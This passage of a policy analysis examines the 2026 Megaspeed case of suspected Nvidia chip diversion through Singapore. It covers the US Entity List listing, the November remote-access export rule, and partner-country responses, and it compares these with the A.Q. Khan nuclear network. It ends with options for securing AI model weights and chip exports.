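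Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled exports. In November 2026, news reports said that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China calls the accusation groundless. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's Office had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that Commerce had not.

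Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days later. According to Reuters, she accused his department of delaying despite repeated warnings and of suspending an inquiry into Megaspeed. She also argued that the 25 per cent fee gave the government "a perverse financial incentive" to approve exports. Lutnick's spokesperson declined to comment.

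The alleged suspension is disputed. The Taiwanese report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) summarises a New York Times story about the case. According to the Times, Commerce stopped its inquiry and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted investigators, saying a senior Commerce official had agreed to it. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. In a joint statement, the two departments said only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection.

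On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies, including one owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, to the Entity List. In its rule, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place. Nvidia had already been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months. The listing still matters because it covers other American suppliers, and it may make spare parts harder to get.

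Jensen Huang's account changed over three days. In a statement to two House committees on 1 December, he said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In his statement to the Senate, he said that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version. Huang also testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. That is suspicious but not proof, since a data centre may have promised its customers confidentiality.

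Huang said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. A Republican senator has asked for letters from Commerce that would show what the department told Nvidia about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

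### What the partner countries have done

Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that break its laws or use the country to evade foreign ones. Its police investigated Megaspeed and Alice Huang over possible false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence of an offence. They concluded that Huang had knowingly given them inaccurate information, and they issued a warning and barred her from returning for doing so, according to Tham (2026), *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. In a separate case in February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia.

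Singapore has since continued to investigate Megaspeed. In AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026), a minister said Singapore and the United States would keep in contact over Megaspeed and over investigations involving Supermicro, an American server maker. The two governments are also designing a mechanism to help American authorities enforce US chip controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026).

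Since July 2025, Malaysia has used its 2010 export control law to require anyone exporting or trans-shipping advanced American AI chips to notify the government 30 days ahead and obtain a permit. This gives officials a record to check, but a smuggler who lies about a crate's contents will not apply for a permit.

In November 2025 Washington authorised G42, an Emirati technology company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that the United Arab Emirates accepted before the chips arrived. An agreement like this settles in advance what inspectors may see, something Washington never did with Khan Research Laboratories.

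### The new rule for five countries

A week before it listed Megaspeed, the Commerce Department issued a rule that affects whole countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the rule describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

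The rule also covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face possible restrictions. Systems that recommend products or videos to users are exempt.

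For partner governments, the most important passage is a warning. Commerce says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system. This is closer to a threat of state accountability than anything Washington said publicly to Pakistan about Khan. Commerce did not claim the rule as its own work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

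Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country could manage the rule's effect on trans-shipment. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue but only 1 per cent of the chips' use, according to figures from 2025. Most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to another country, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling, but Singaporean customs officers never see most of those chips. The rule's effect on data centres could be more serious. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that it could end South-East Asia's boom in building them.

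### How far the comparison with Khan holds

Khan ran a state laboratory and sold its equipment, while Megaspeed is a private company. No public evidence suggests that Singapore's government approved or knew of any diversion, and a state is not normally responsible for private sales it did not direct. Singapore's position is therefore closer to Malaysia's in 2003, when a private factory there made parts for Khan, than to Pakistan's. Washington asked Malaysia for help and did not penalise it.

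The comparison with Pakistan would be closer if a government-controlled company diverted the chips. The chairman of the Emirati company G42, for instance, has also been the Emirates' national security adviser. If a company with such ties diverted chips, its government would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

Investigators have also had far better access than they had to Khan. Singapore let American agents enter Megaspeed's premises and question its chief executive within about a year and a half after the American investigation began. Much of the evidence is in the United States, because the manufacturer is American and Commerce could ask it for sales records. In the Khan case, the equivalent records were in Pakistan, which would not release them.

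But access has not settled the case. The agents saw what was at one site in June 2025, and Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. When Singapore barred Alice Huang, it removed an important witness from the jurisdiction of the police who had questioned her. Some of the most disputed questions are about what American officials did, so Congress is now demanding the kind of disclosure from the Commerce Department and Nvidia that critics once demanded from Pakistan.

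Washington sanctioned people and firms in the Khan network but spared Pakistan, which refused interviews. In 2026, by contrast, it listed Megaspeed and also restricted chip exports to Singapore, which had allowed an interview. The administration presented the restriction as a precaution, so it did not need the formal finding against Singapore that the nuclear sanctions laws would have required. A precaution is quicker to impose but could discourage cooperation, because a government that opens its companies to inspection gains little if it faces the same licence requirement as one that does not. The rule's summary contains a threat to countries that tolerate evasion but no promise to those that prevent it. Singapore and the United States are discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean users, which could correct this.

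Partners also differ in what they can offer Washington or withhold from it. Pakistan controlled the roads to Afghanistan and was hunting al-Qaeda. Singapore lets American warships use its naval base and is an important business centre, but it depends on American chips, and Washington can stop the next shipment. In 2004 the United States could withhold F-16s, but Khan's customers already had the centrifuges and Pakistan could make more without American help. Washington has more leverage when it controls the goods that leak, as long as partners cannot get what they need from Chinese suppliers.

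The stronger reason for restraint in 2026 was to avoid raising tensions with China. For that reason, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the administration has held back from listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms flagged as security risks. Before Megaspeed, Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025. This closely resembles the Khan case, in which officials also had evidence about a leak and a diplomatic goal that acting on it might damage. The administration can act despite such a goal. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), it issued the November rule on the day Trump left for a trip that included talks with Xi Jinping.

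Smuggled chips are also less of a lasting problem than centrifuge technology. A buyer could copy a sample centrifuge, but copying an H100 takes one of the most advanced factories in the world. Chips also wear out, need spare parts and fall behind newer ones. If Washington stops the smuggling, the advantage from chips already smuggled will shrink, though any model already trained on them will remain.

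Inspectors can also count chips. If a data centre in Malaysia bought 10,000 and inspectors find 7,000, they know 3,000 are missing and can ask for the shipping papers. Counting does not detect rental, because all 10,000 chips may be in their racks while a Chinese customer uses them from abroad. Investigators would then need the data centre's customer contracts, payment records and computer logs, which only the company or its government can provide.

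### Why model weights are a different problem

A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are stored as computer data. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second. As with the bomb design on the Tinner family's computers, inspectors could not detect the copying by counting equipment, because nothing would be missing.

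In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove copies but could not recover those that people had already saved. The weights leaked from a research programme, not through a foreign government, and the model was weak by today's standards.

Weights could leak through a partner country because companies run their models in data centres around the world, which requires loading the weights onto machines there. An employee, a hacker or an official of the host government might then copy them. That would resemble Khan's copying of Urenco's designs more than his later sale of the technology.

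Stolen weights are more dangerous than blueprints in that anyone with suitable chips can run a copied model almost at once, whereas Khan's customers spent years trying to turn drawings into working machines. Chip controls are thus a second line of defence, since a thief without enough computing power can make less use of the weights. Weights are less dangerous in that their commercial and military edge may not last long, because developers release better models every few months. A stolen model will still work, as a bomb design from the 1960s does, and any help it can give with, say, cyberattacks will last until defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits.

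In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control both chips and weights with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Countries and companies that accepted security requirements would have had access to the best American models and to large numbers of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The controls that replaced it deal with chips and computing power.

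Penalizing a partner cannot undo the copying of model weights, so security conditions have to be in place before the weights arrive. One useful condition would limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At 10 million bits a second, copying a one-terabyte file of weights would take more than nine days, which would give guards a chance to notice. Another condition would give the decryption keys to the developer's staff rather than the host.

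After a theft, speed would matter more than it did with Khan. Before the data centre overwrote its records, investigators would need to see who had logged in and where the data went. A host government that took six months over access logs, as Pakistan did over the uranium metal document, might provide them too late to stop a thief from passing on the stolen file.

### What Washington could ask of a partner

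Officials and members of Congress have proposed or adopted several measures against chip diversion. The last three entries in the table are inferences from the Khan case, and none of the people named here proposed them.

| Measure | Origin | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the firm on the Entity List | Bessent and several agencies urged it for Megaspeed; Commerce did it | Needs only evidence of risk and no finding against a government | The owners can set up another company |
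| Require licences for a whole country | The November rule | Covers new front companies as soon as they appear | Burdens honest buyers and may move the trade next door |
| Penalise countries that tolerate evasion | Threatened in the November rule | Gives a careless government a reason to act | Officials who value the partner can avoid deciding |
| Give Congress more control over chip exports | Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks | Commerce could not delay alone | Slower decisions, and more room for party politics |
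| Make chips report their location | A bill by Senator Tom Cotton | Reveals a move without the partner's help | Does not detect remote rental, and smugglers may disable it |
| Offer easier licences in return for specified help | Inference | The partner can earn the benefit by its own actions | It may lack the legal power to give the help |
| Publish the reasons for excusing a partner | Inference | Shows the public what the United States is accepting | May embarrass the partner or expose intelligence |
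| Agree security terms before weights arrive | Inference, though the 2025 rule used a similar idea | Acts before the loss becomes permanent | Some partners may choose a supplier with fewer demands |

Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of several relevant bills. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring cloud access under export control law. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has proposed letting Congress block some chip sales to rival powers, as it can block arms sales. Hanson reports that some proposals for tighter controls could become part of the year-end defence bill. Any bill not enacted by early January will lapse with the current Congress.

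Blacklisting firms is the easiest of these measures to defend, but a list of names cannot keep up with people who want to evade it, because a company's name may mean little. Megaspeed had a different name until 2023, and when a journalist visited the registered address of its parent company, Swiftdata, in November 2026, an interior design firm occupied it. Neither fact shows that either company did anything wrong.

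Country-wide licences avoid that problem but have serious drawbacks. A hospital or university in Singapore now needs permission for chips that it could buy freely in October, and smugglers can look for a country that is not yet on the list. Commerce can add that country only after it notices the new route. The licences are easiest to justify where a government will not help, because American officials then have no other way to tell honest buyers from dishonest ones.

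The Khan case suggests making that distinction explicit. Washington could tell every partner in advance what it expects when investigators find a serious discrepancy, such as:

- entry to the data centre within days;
- shipping, payment and customer records within a month;
- interviews with named employees, with local officials present if the partner wishes.

In the example of the 3,000 missing chips, a Malaysian government that did these things would keep easier licences for its other companies, even if investigators never found the chips. If it refused, Washington would suspend new licences for large data centres there until it let the inspectors in. Unlike Pakistan under Ackerman's 2005 bill, Malaysia could always end the penalty by its own actions.

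Such a scheme could fail as section 203 did if it let officials accept vague "cooperation" in place of an interview. It would also need a waiver for emergencies, and the president should have to explain each use publicly. A common standard for many countries, as in Resolution 1540, would make the demands look less like punishment of one country, but it would take longer to agree on and would still need somebody to enforce it.

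Partners would have reasonable objections. Singapore has laws on privacy and police procedure, and it may not be able to order a foreign company's employee to talk to American agents. Washington would also be asking for openness that its own Commerce Department has been slow to show Congress. If American agencies promised in return to share early what they knew about a suspect company, that would answer part of this objection. Such sharing might have helped Singapore's police when they questioned Alice Huang in 2025.
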